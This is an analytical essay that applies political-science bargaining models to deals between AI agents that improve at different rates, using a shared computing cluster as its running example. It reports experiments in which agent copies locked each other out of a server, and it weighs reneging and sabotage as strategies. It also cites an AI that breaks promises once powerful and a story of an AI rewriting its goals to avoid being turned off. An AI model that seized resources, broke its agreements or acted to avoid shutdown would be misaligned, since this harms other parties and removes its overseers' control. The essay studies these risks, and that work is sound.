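# Shifting relative power and contracts between AI agents that improve at different rates

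## What contracts, power and merging mean for AI agents

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, and they increasingly have to make deals with each other. A deal that suits both agents when they sign it may later stop suiting one of them, because they improve at different speeds. Political scientists who study why states go to war developed much of the theory on this problem. Goldstein (2025) applied their bargaining models to a possible war between AI and humanity, and the same models fit two AI agents with different goals.

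Two agents that work for different companies might agree to share a computing cluster. The slower-improving agent, S, gets 60 percent of the hours, and the faster-improving agent, F, gets 40 percent. Both do better than they would by fighting over the machines. But as F's developers improve it, F eventually becomes able to shut S out of the cluster. F then has to decide whether to keep giving up 60 percent of the hours. S can foresee this from the start, so it has to decide whether to sign the agreement at all.

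Small versions of this situation already exist. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks, private deadlines and a single shared machine for running code. The agents bid credits for time on it and could message each other privately before voting on the order. Agents running recent models set up standing arrangements, such as taking turns, and sometimes gave up a better slot to keep an earlier deal. Some of these arrangements later broke down into bidding wars. In one variant, one agent started with 1,500 credits and the others with 1,000. With the model GLM-5.3, the richer agent won first place in the queue in 45 percent of rounds while it still had most of its credits, but in only 11 percent once it had spent more than two thirds of them. With some other models, the head start lasted. Unlike a budget, which an agent uses up, F's advantage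 grows, and that makes the sharing problem harder.

### Contracts and enforcement

A contract is an agreement that limits what both parties may do afterwards. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines a contract more precisely as a set of permitted pairs of strategies, one for each party. A pair is permitted if the terms hold with at least a chosen probability, say 95 percent, when the two agents follow it. The definition allows for some failures because even an honest party can miss a delivery when the world is uncertain. Terms can also depend on events. For example, the cluster contract might give S 60 percent of the hours in a normal week and 70 percent in a week after an outage.

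That definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep the contract. A party reneges when it breaks an agreement, or forces new terms, because it now gains more by doing so than by keeping the agreement. F reneges if it seizes S's hours outright, or if it tells S to accept either 30 percent from now on or nothing. Sajja and colleagues note that keeping a contract may not be rational for either party on its own, even when both would gain if they could bind themselves. Repeated dealings, reputation, arbitration or penalties can change that.

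Enforcement means whatever makes breaking an agreement impossible or unprofitable. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests several forms of it in a board game where two agents need each other's coloured chips to cross certain squares. In one form, a program hands over the promised chip when the other agent moves onto the square that requires it, and an agent that doesn't have the chip it promised scores zero for the whole game. In another, a separate AI model acts as judge, rereading the negotiation at every turn and deciding whether the agreement covers the move. Unlike the rigid program, the judge can handle loosely worded promises, but it is less predictable because it has to interpret them.

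Penalties work less well on AI agents than on people or companies. As *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out, many agents exist for one task and then disappear, so there is no agent left to penalize. Its framework automatically stops an agent when it exceeds its limits. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose preventing breaches altogether. A third party that both sides trust would run a program that blocks any action the agent cannot prove is within the contract.

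Where enforcement is missing or too weak, the agents may face a commitment problem, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes as an inability to make credible threats or promises. Both agents prefer a deal to conflict, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it. The problem can arise even if F sincerely intends to keep the contract, because its promise is about what it will do later, when it has better options than it has now.

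### Power and capability

In this setting, an agent's power is what it could secure for itself by acting alone now, whatever the other agent does. This amount is called its lock-in payoff. The idea comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), whose examples include launching a war, mounting a coup, and burying a policy so deep in the bureaucracy that political rivals cannot easily undo it. On a shared cluster, an agent might seize machines, sabotage the other agent's jobs or cut off its access. An agent's relative power is its lock-in payoff compared with the other's.

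A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a set of test problems, not its bargaining power. In the board game of Wyse and colleagues, the same model plays both sides, so the red player's bargaining advantage on some boards comes entirely from the layout. On these boards, red can reach its goal with its own chips, while the blue player needs at least one chip from red. Without cooperation, red can score 70 points and blue scores 0.

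Access can matter as much as layout. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program on the same server, but in a different programming language. In many runs, one copy ended the dispute by locking the others out. The copies had equal ability, and the one that acted first got control of the server. But having control did not determine how a copy would use it. With the model Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out and then restored their access. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

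Capability still affects power. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, measures the power of two states by each side's chance of winning a war, which depends on the size and quality of the armies, the economies behind them, the skill of the commanders and factors nobody can predict. A smarter model is something like a better commander, but how much it helps depends on what the agent controls. An upgrade that raises F's coding score may add nothing to its lock-in payoff if the cluster's permissions keep F away from S's machines. A leaked administrator password could raise that payoff enormously without any change to the model.

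### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that the cluster produces benefits worth 1 each period, and S and F can divide them as they like.

Each agent acts to maximise the expected value of its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For simplicity, each agent's utility equals the benefits it receives, so an even chance of getting 10 or nothing is as good to it as a certain 5.

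The agents also care somewhat less about later benefits. The discount factor says how much a benefit in the next period is worth today, as a fraction of its value. Here it is 0.9 for both agents, so a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. Adding up the whole stream gives

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Now suppose that either agent can start a conflict over the cluster. The conflict destroys a tenth of the stream's value and gives the winner everything that remains, which is worth 9. The loser gets nothing. In Powell's notation, an agent that wins with probability p has a lock-in payoff of

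p(1 − d) / (1 − δ),

where d is the fraction that fighting destroys and δ is the discount factor. With d = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the payoff is 9 times the agent's chance of winning.

F would win with probability 0.4 today. From the next period on, thanks to its faster growth, it would win with probability 0.7.

| | Chance of winning today | Lock-in payoff today | Chance of winning next period | Lock-in payoff next period |
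|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (slower) | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| F (faster) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Both together | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The last column gives payoffs valued at the start of the next period, so F's 6.3 is worth 0.9 × 6.3 = 5.67 today. There is a large power shift between the two periods, as F's lock-in payoff rises from two thirds of S's to more than twice S's.

Peace is worth 10 in total and conflict 9, so the agents have a surplus of 1 to share if they avoid fighting. Today, both prefer peace to conflict if S gets more than 5.4 and F gets more than 3.6. A 60/40 split that both could count on permanently would meet these conditions, since it would be worth 6 to S and 4 to F. Any fixed share for S between 54 and 64 percent would also work.

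This does not depend on the particular numbers. Slantchev shows that when war uses up resources and peace does not, there are always divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, even if one side is certain to lose. If F were sure to win, it could get 9 by fighting, but S might still bargain for part of the remaining 1, because F would lose that 1 in a fight.

If the cluster could not be divided, say because each agent's job needed all of it, the agents could still make a deal. Powell's solution is a lottery. The agents could draw lots for the whole cluster, with a 0.6 chance for S and a 0.4 chance for F. Their expected payoffs would again be 6 and 4, since nobody destroys anything. But the loser has to accept the draw instead of fighting, so an indivisible prize is another commitment problem.

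Two simplifications limit how widely the example applies. First, both agents know all the numbers, including how fast F will grow. Powell deliberately leaves out uncertainty, since misjudging each other's strength can be enough to make parties fight, and a model that included both misjudgment and shifting power would make it hard to tell which caused the fight. Second, the example assumes F's growth doesn't depend on the deal. In reality, F might use its cluster hours to improve itself, and then the split would affect the power shift.

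Even with these simplifications, the 60/40 split gives F a reason to fight, because F will have benefits worth only 4 still to come at a time when it could lock in 6.3 by force. This happens even though there is a surplus of 1 both today and next period, which means that some deal is always better for both agents than conflict.

### Merging, or a better contract

A merger instead replaces the agents' separate goals with one shared utility function. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed that two AIs could build a third one to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transfer all their information and assets to it. The weights could be, for example, 0.6 for S's utility and 0.4 for F's. Alternatively, both agents could keep running and rewrite themselves to pursue the shared function.

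Dai compared this choice with the one two companies face. Companies that trade have to pay for bargaining and for enforcing their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of those costs but have to pay to get managers and employees to serve the firm's interests instead of their own. Dai argued that AIs could largely avoid this last problem because they would need to check the new AI's goals only once, while building it.

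S and F can both foresee the power shift. One view is that they should merge, because once F has adopted the shared goal, it has no separate interest to pursue with its extra power. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* goes further and argues that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves.

Critics of that view reply that a merger is just another contract that needs enforcement. Something has to ensure that F adopts the shared function and keeps it, and agents with such a guarantee could use it to bind F to an ordinary contract. Dai partly agreed, accepting that agents that rewrite themselves can merge only if they can enforce and verify the agreement, perhaps with help from a trusted third party.

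Contracts may also be able to survive unequal growth without any change to the agents' goals, for instance if they let F's share of the cluster rise as F's power grows.

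## The case that unequal growth breaks contracts

S and F would lose a tenth of the cluster's value by fighting over it, so some split always leaves both better off than fighting. The same is true of states, yet they still go to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that most explanations of war don't address this puzzle. Both sides know in advance that they will lose something by fighting, so an explanation has to identify what prevents them from agreeing on a split instead. It isn't enough that no world government stops them from fighting, or that one side expects to gain more than it loses.

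Fearon found two answers convincing. One is bluffing. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other side does, and has reason to exaggerate them. The other is the commitment problem, which unequal growth creates even between parties that know everything about each other.

In Fearon's account, a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than a future attack, as people often describe it. He gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled the Gulf's oil could have charged more for it, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

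S is in the same position. Next period, F could lock in 6.3 and S only 2.7, so any peaceful split of the 10 would leave S with between 27 and 37 percent. If S signs the 60/40 contract and F reopens it as soon as it can, S gets 0.6 now and between 2.7 and 3.7 next period. In today's value, that totals between 3.03 and 3.93, which is less than the 5.4 S gets by using its power today.

Fearon notes that S, the declining side, has a commitment problem too, because it can't credibly threaten to fight next period unless F keeps to the original terms. Once F is stronger, S would get only 2.7 by fighting, so it would back down and take any offer slightly better. Even if F fully believed the threat, S could get no more than 37 percent, because F would rather fight than give up more.

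### How much F can promise

Powell turned this reasoning into a test. F has to offer S a deal worth at least 5.4 to keep it from acting today. The most generous offer S could believe has two parts.

1. In the current period, F can give S the whole flow of benefits, which is worth 1.
2. From the next period on, F can lock in 6.3 by force, so S won't believe any promise that leaves F with less. The stream will then be worth 10, which leaves at most 10 − 6.3 = 3.7 for S. That is worth 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.33 today.

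Together the two parts come to

1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.3) = 4.33.

This is less than 5.4, so S acts now, even if F offers it the entire cluster for the first period.

For the general version, let B be the value of the whole stream, M_S(t) and M_F(t) the two lock-in payoffs in period t, and δ the discount factor. The deal fails when

M_S(t) > 1 + δ[B − M_F(t+1)].

The stream consists of 1 today plus an identical stream that starts next period, so B = 1 + δB, and the right-hand side is the same as B − δM_F(t+1). Rearranging and subtracting M_F(t) from both sides gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

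δM_F(t+1) − M_F(t) > B − [M_S(t) + M_F(t)].

The left side is the growth in F's lock-in payoff, and the right side is the surplus from staying at peace. In the example, the growth is 5.67 − 3.6 = 2.07, which exceeds the surplus of 1, so the deal fails.

Put more simply, the condition holds because the two agents' claims add up to more than the stream is worth. S can secure 5.4 today, and F can secure something next period that is worth 5.67 today. Together these come to 11.07, but the stream is worth only 10.

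Better negotiating can't overcome this. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved the result for a broad class of games in which the players' situation changes from one period to the next. If the condition holds at some point on every path that avoids waste, at least one player will always gain by departing from such a path.

A deal would still be possible if the power shift were smaller. F's chance of winning could rise from 0.4 to about 0.568 before S did better by acting. F would be stronger than S at that point, so being overtaken does not by itself make S act.

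The limit depends heavily on how destructive a conflict would be. If fighting destroyed 19 percent of the stream instead of 10, the deal would survive F's jump to 0.7. If fighting destroyed nothing, F's chance could rise by only about 0.044. Deals between agents that can take over machines without damaging them, say by changing a password, would therefore survive only small shifts in power.

Patience makes the problem worse. As the discount factor approaches 1, the largest tolerable increase falls from 0.168 to about 0.111, because S cares more about the long period in which it will be weak. In ordinary repeated dealings, patience has the opposite effect, because a party that values future cooperation has more to lose by cheating. The difference arises because F's growth changes the game over time. Powell explains that when the same game repeats unchanged, neither side's lock-in payoff grows,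 so his condition can never hold, and sufficiently patient players can always sustain some efficient arrangement.

Acting early leaves both agents worse off than a 60/40 split that F could never reopen. F gets 3.6 instead of 4 because it can't commit to keeping the split, so it has a reason to look for remedies such as posting a bond or limiting its growth.

A first-mover advantage can also break a deal, even if neither side is growing. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, since the one who gets shot can't retaliate later.

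If striking first in the cluster example added more than about 0.056 to either agent's chance of winning, the two agents' payoffs from striking first would add up to more than 10, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often so large, and thinks they usually just leave less room for agreement. Such advantages may matter more on a shared server, where one program can lock out another in a single step.

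### Slow growth

Krainin (2017) argues in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow shifts can also cause war if they go on for long enough. If so, F can't always avoid trouble by growing slowly, though Powell's condition might suggest it can because it compares each period only with the next.

Suppose that F's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in two steps of 0.15. Each step passes Powell's test because F's lock-in payoff grows by less than the surplus of 1. It grows by 0.9 × 4.95 − 3.6 = 0.855 in the first step and by 0.9 × 6.3 − 4.95 = 0.72 in the second.

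The deal fails anyway. The one-period test assumes that next period F would settle for the 4.95 it could then lock in. But F would by then be only one period away from being able to lock in 6.3, which would already be worth 5.67 to it. The best that F can credibly offer is to give S the whole cluster for two periods and 37 percent from then on:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 3.7 = 4.90.

S still does better by taking 5.4 today.

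| F's chance of winning in successive periods | Most that F can promise S | S's lock-in payoff today | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.7 | 4.33 | 5.4 | No |
| 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 | 4.90 | 5.4 | No |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 5.41 | 5.4 | Just |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 5.28 | 5.4 | No |

In each row, F's chance of winning stays at its last value from then on.

With three steps of 0.10, the deal survives by less than 0.01, but its terms are very different from those of the original contract. S gets the whole cluster for three periods, and then F gets 63 percent of it permanently.

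If F grows by one more step at the same speed, the deal breaks again. So S needs to know both how fast F is growing and where that growth will stop. If F gained only 0.09 per period, S could be promised about 5.48, enough for the deal to hold, even if F kept growing until it was certain to win.

If F's chance stayed at 0.4 for two periods and then jumped straight to 0.7, the contract would still break, because S could wait until the period before the jump, when it would face the same choice between 4.33 and 5.4 as in the one-step case.

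Powell doubted that differences in economic growth shift military power fast enough to cause wars in this way, though he said it is very hard to find realistic numbers for such simple models. The multi-step calculations weaken that doubt somewhat, because shifts that look harmless one at a time can be too large in total.

### When the deal itself shifts power

If F uses its cluster hours to improve itself, every hour S concedes makes F a stronger bargainer in the next negotiation.

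Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem for two states dividing territory. In each period, one state proposes a new border and the other accepts it or fights. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Neither state can promise to stop making demands once it has grown.

Fearon found that such a promise problem doesn't lead to war if power changes smoothly with territory and the states can divide the territory as finely as they like. The stronger side can always find a demand small enough that the other would rather give in than fight. It then makes another small demand in each later period. Political scientists call these salami tactics.

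In the simplest version of the model, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Each slice then has size c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor and c is the damage a war would do to the state making the concessions. Suppose S starts with 60 percent of the cluster, δ is 0.9, and a fight would do S damage equal to one period's output from the whole cluster. F can take one more percentage point each period, because fighting over a single point is never worth it for S, and after 60 periods S has nothing.

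Whether the slicing stops depends on how strongly a larger share affects the odds of winning. If each extra hour changed F's chance of winning by only half as much as in the simplest version, F's share would settle at 70 percent and S would keep 30. If each hour had a larger effect than in that version, the agent with the initial advantage would gradually take nearly everything. Fearon shows that this general pattern holds for many other ways of bargaining, as long as both sides can choose to fight in any period.

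War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power. Fearon's example is a mountain range or river where controlling land on the far side gives a state a sudden military advantage. The weaker state may then prefer to fight over a small strip of land of little value in itself, because of what the other state could demand after gaining it. Hours on a cluster are easy to divide, but administrator rights are more like that strip of land, because granting even one can shift power suddenly. S might safely concede another hour a week and still have good reason to fight over a single permission.

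Smooth growth leads to a peaceful carve-up in Fearon's 1996 model because a state there grows stronger only by gaining territory. The other side can stop that growth by refusing further concessions, so the stronger side has to keep each demand small enough to be accepted. In the earlier calculation, where two steps of 0.15 broke the contract, F's improvement came from its developers and would have continued even if S had refused to give up any hours. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how much of F's improvement relies on the shared machines.

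### Applying the argument to AI

Writers on AI have applied this reasoning to several pairs of opponents, but only some of it carries over to contracts between two AI agents.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein puts humanity in the role of S and AI systems with conflicting goals in the role of F. He gives three reasons to expect a power shift: AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may start to improve themselves. He considers sudden gains especially dangerous, partly because they leave the declining side little time to build up its strength, find allies or reach a settlement.

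These reasons apply equally to F, and S could benefit from them too. Only the difference between the two rates shifts relative power. If both agents gained the same new ability in the same week, their chances of winning might not change.

Goldstein also worries about bargains that shift power, such as a right for AI systems to improve themselves. He sees no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement would shift power somewhat. In Fearon's 1996 model, small concessions can be better for both sides than fighting when power changes smoothly, so he may be too pessimistic about such cases. But the compromise may be bad for the weaker side, which could keep losing power for as long as it keeps agreeing.

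Other parts of Goldstein's case fit two AI agents less well. He expects humans and AIs to misjudge each other's strength because they are so different and have no record of past conflicts. Two agents built on similar models might judge each other much more accurately. That would remove one cause of conflict but leave the commitment problem.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. A vastly stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, and he thinks bargaining models are of little use in that case. The same limit applies to S and F if F becomes so capable that it could take over the cluster without losing anything. Goldstein also notes that a rising power may have less reason to demand new terms if it gains from trade with the other side. If F needs work that only S can do, a conflict would also destroy that trade, so the deal can survive a larger shift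 in power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a more lopsided deal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. Humanity could still shut down a young AI but agrees to let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In exchange, the AI promises to spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future that humans would like.

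They argue that humans shouldn't accept a young AI's promise about how it will act later. In their view, an AI is unlikely to value keeping promises for its own sake, and nobody will be able to punish it for breaking its word once it is superintelligent. Even if the young AI could bind its later self, humans couldn't tell it apart from one that was lying or mistaken about what it would do. They compare humans to a used-car buyer who can't tell whether a car runs and so has good reason to turn down honest sellers as well as dishonest ones.

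They also treat the young AI and the mature one as different parties, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. This is a problem for S because the F that signs the cluster contract may be replaced by a new model within months, and S needs a promise that binds the replacement.

Yudkowsky and Soares still think that two superintelligences could make binding deals with each other, either by reading each other's minds in detail or by jointly building a third AI that both trust and gradually handing power to it. Their institute's earlier research included a program called FairBot, which examines another program's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

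S may well fall between the human and the superintelligence in this argument. It might be able to inspect F's current code and weights much better than a person could. But it has to predict how F will behave after several rounds of improvement, when F may be considerably smarter than S. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that kind of prediction as far harder than checking whether an AI now believes that it will keep its word. So S's ability to read F becomes less useful the faster F grows relative to S, which is also when S needs it most.

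In a third version of the argument, the parties are states and AI is the source of their power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025) estimates that a country that develops superintelligence alone would have a better-than-even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all others. Rivals might accept this if the leading country could guarantee that it would share the benefits and respect their independence. Since it can't, they may have a self-interested reason to attack before it develops superintelligence.

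This version is the closest to Powell's original model, but it depends on AI giving one state the ability to overpower another. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI couldn't count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. It couldn't test such an attack realistically, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a large lead in capability would raise the leading state's lock-in payoff very little.

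Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could provoke an attack even if the advantage is imaginary.

If S can still make the cluster's machines useless to anyone who seizes them, F doesn't have much more to gain by force as its test scores rise. But S has to know that this protection will keep working against a smarter F. If S even suspects that F is about to find a way around it, S may act on that suspicion.

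### Failures without a fight

Most failed contracts between AI agents would probably involve no fight, and the least visible failure is a deal that neither side proposes. Fearon's example is from 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Fearon suggests that Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but such a promise was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". This problem made Germany more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

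If S turns down the cluster contract for the same reason, the records show no breach or conflict, only two agents each running their own smaller set of machines. Someone reading the records might easily conclude that the agents were bad at negotiating.

The agents may also sign but hold back investments that would benefit both. Suppose S could write a better scheduling program that would raise the cluster's output by a tenth from next period on. The improvement would be worth 0.9 in today's value, and S would have to give up 0.5 to make it. With a guaranteed 60 percent of the output, S would gain 0.54 and do the work. But S expects F to force its share down to at most 37 percent next period. S would then gain at most 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 it would give up, so it doesn't write the program, and the agents lose a net benefit of 0.4.

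F can force the terms open just as quietly. It doesn't have to seize anything if both agents know that it could. It can ask for a review of the contract, point out that circumstances have changed, and get 63 percent or more. If S had expected the contract to last, its losses would be as real as after an attack. If F's power depends on its share of the hours, the same thing can happen through many small revisions, none of which looks like a breach.

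S could also protect itself by insisting on a permanent partition of the cluster, with 60 percent of the machines reserved for S. This would be wasteful, because machines would sit idle whenever one agent had too little work and the other too much. If the partition wasted a tenth of the output, S would get 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, the same amount it would expect from a conflict. Because 5.4 is more than F's best credible offer of 4.33, S would prefer either the partition or a conflict to that offer.

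Political parties do something similar. Powell discusses research by Rui de Figueiredo on parties that rarely win elections. When such a party takes office, it has reason to protect its policies with rigid procedures that its opponents can't easily undo, even though the rigidity makes the policies less effective. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when they expected to lose control of the legislature. Powell considers such cases the best direct evidence for his mechanism, because a change of majority shifts power much more suddenly than economic growth does.

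Guarding against F also uses resources. Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state can deter its rival only by paying for a large army every year, and eventually prefers one attempt to remove the threat. S might likewise spend more and more of its computing time monitoring F, checking its own permissions and keeping backups. This would reduce what S gains from the contract even if F never broke a term.

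## The case that merging removes the incentive to renege

If two sides draw lots instead of fighting, the loser can still go to war. Dai gave an example in the discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post from 2019. Two countries both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them 1 trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could still go to war, so B would fall with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B could instead surrender in return for compensation for giving up its one-in-ten chance of avoiding conquest, but A could take the compensation back once it controlled B.

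Dai thinks that enforcing deals is usually a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than agreeing on terms. In a large company, everyone might gain if all the staff stopped shirking and fighting over budgets, but nobody can enforce such a deal.

The die roll fails because the loser keeps its own goal and army. If A and B first merged into one agent, and the die then decided whose goal that agent would pursue, there would be no separate loser to start the war. The case for merging S and F rests on the same idea.

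### What changes after a merger

Under a contract, F's best choice changes when its lock-in payoff rises, even though its goal stays the same. After a merger, no agent ranks outcomes by how much F alone gets, so no agent has a reason to seize S's hours for F. The improvements that would have made F dangerous to S now make the joint agent better at serving both original goals. When the joint agent later reconsiders its plan, it uses the same function with the same weights, so it still finds the old plan best.

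*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a story. An AI that cares only about making paperclips reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but its later self would break that promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and the programmers would probably know this. So the AI rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This is a good move by its original goal, because it expects to make more paperclips with a mixed goal than if it were turned off. Because its goal has changed, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

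Miller and colleagues also describe a change of goals that falls well short of a merger. In their example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, and she can foresee that. Alice could rely on the promise if the AI visibly changed its goals so that breaking its word would bring it a large loss of utility. This suggests that an agent able to change its own goals could bind itself to an ordinary contract in much the same way.

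*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* doubts that an AI would value promise-keeping for its own sake. A merger doesn't require the AIs to value it, because the joint agent has no incentive to renege.

### The cluster with one goal

In the running example, each agent's utility equals the benefits it receives. This is a problem for a merger because no choice of weights makes the joint agent prefer a 60/40 split. If the merged function puts a weight of 0.6 on S's utility and 0.4 on F's, each unit of benefit adds 0.6 to the total if it goes to S but only 0.4 if it goes to F, so the joint agent gives S the whole cluster. With a weight on S below 0.5, it gives F everything. At exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between all possible splits.

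The agents can avoid this problem by drawing lots once to decide which goal the joint agent will adopt. If S's goal wins with probability q, S expects 10q and F expects 10(1 − q), which is what they would get from a permanent split that gives S the fraction q. Both therefore prefer merging to fighting today if q is between 0.54 and 0.64.

If the agents draw lots before pooling their machines, the loser can back out, just as country A could. So they have to give up separate control before anyone knows the result, which raises practical problems of handover and verification.

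Many goals have diminishing returns, and then the agents don't need a lottery. Suppose that each agent's utility in a period is the square root of its share of the cluster. Going from nothing to a quarter of the cluster is then worth as much as going from a quarter to all of it. The joint agent chooses S's share x to maximise

w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x),

where w is the weight on S. The best split satisfies x / (1 − x) = [w / (1 − w)]². A weight of about 0.55 on S therefore gives a steady 60/40 split, worth 10√0.6 = 7.75 to S and 10√0.4 = 6.32 to F.

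The winner of a fight would still keep nine tenths of the stream, which is now worth 10√0.9 = 9.49. Today S would win with probability 0.6 and F with probability 0.4, so S could expect 5.69 from fighting and F could expect 3.79, and both prefer the 60/40 split. But once F's chance of winning has risen to 0.7, it can expect 0.7 × 9.49 = 6.64 from a fight, more than the 6.32 it gets under the contract.

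The joint agent would rank the same choices differently:

| Choice after F has grown | Value to F alone | Value by the joint function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 60/40 split | 6.32 | 7.11 |
| Fight for the cluster | 6.64 | 4.55 |
| Give F everything without a fight | 10.00 | 4.49 |

After a merger there are no longer two sides, so the fight in the second row is hypothetical. Under the joint function, a fight would have scored 4.84 before F grew, so F's growth makes fighting look slightly worse instead of better.

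F's growth may also raise the cluster's output. If better scheduling increased output by half, the joint agent would still divide it 60/40, because the increase multiplies both square roots by the same factor. S would get 0.9 units per period instead of 0.6. Under a contract, F might demand new terms after the same improvement.

With square-root utilities, the agents might avoid a fight even without merging, because both dislike gambling on the whole cluster. F could credibly promise S up to 56 percent from next period on. But S would then accept as little as 8 percent to avoid a fight, so it can't count on getting close to 56. If S gets 60 percent this period, it gains from fighting now only if it expects less than about 30 percent afterwards. Even if merging isn't needed to prevent a fight, it protects S from having to bargain again when it is weak.

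### Why the joint agent keeps to its plan

The joint agent would not change its mind when circumstances changed. This follows from Bellman's principle of optimality, a standard result in the theory of planning. If a plan is the best one available at the start, the rest of it is still best at any later point that the plan had a chance of reaching. Otherwise the planner could have improved the original plan by substituting the better continuation.

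*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses this result to study a machine that acts for two parties. At each step, the machine can work out its best action from its present situation and the future alone, without consulting its earlier decisions or treating them as binding. So the joint agent will arrive at the same division of the cluster even if it keeps no record of the agreement between S and F.

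F is just as consistent under a contract. When it signs, its best plan is to keep the contract while it is weak and break it once it is strong, and it later does that. S can predict this, so it has reason to refuse the contract. A merger replaces this plan with another consistent one that S can accept.

The joint agent does need to weigh the two goals properly over time, and this gets harder if S and F discount the future at different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective dynamic choice*, studied groups that choose a common stream of benefits. They showed that if the members differ at all in how they value the future, every efficient way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time unless it simply obeys one member.

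Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, traced this result to the extra assumption that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without that assumption, the group can be consistent. If everyone has the same discount factor, constant weights are enough. Otherwise, each person's weight after t periods must be proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor raised to the power t.

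For example, suppose S's discount factor is 0.9, F's is 0.5, and the joint agent starts with equal weights. It can finish a job next period for a payoff of 1 to each of them, or take one period longer for a payoff of 1.4 to each.

- Seen from today, finishing next period is worth (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70. Waiting is worth 1.4 × (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.742, so the agent plans to wait.
- If it still uses equal weights next period, finishing at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, so it abandons the plan.
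- If it moves the weights to 0.64 for S and 0.36 for F, as Millner and Heal require, waiting is worth 1.06 and the plan stands.

By the fifth period, S's weight would be about 95 percent. F might still accept this at the start, because it cares mostly about the early periods, when it would get more of what it wants. A contract with the same terms would be very fragile, since F would later have almost nothing left to gain from it. But the joint agent has to keep counting time from the original date. If someone rebuilt it in period 5 with equal weights, it would follow a different plan.

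In the cluster example, both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, so fixed weights work.

### Why the merged goal is a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the usual argument for adding the two utilities rather than multiplying them or maximising the smaller one, either of which might seem fairer. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a version of it for two parties who build a machine to act for them.

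Each possible policy for the machine is a point on a graph of the average payoffs to S and F. If the machine can choose randomly between two policies at the start and stick to its choice, it can also reach every point on the straight line between them. The set of reachable points therefore has no dents. S and F want a point on its outer edge, where neither can gain unless the other loses. Any such point lies on a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a weight for S and a weight for F, and the policy at that point maximises the weighted sum of their average payoffs.

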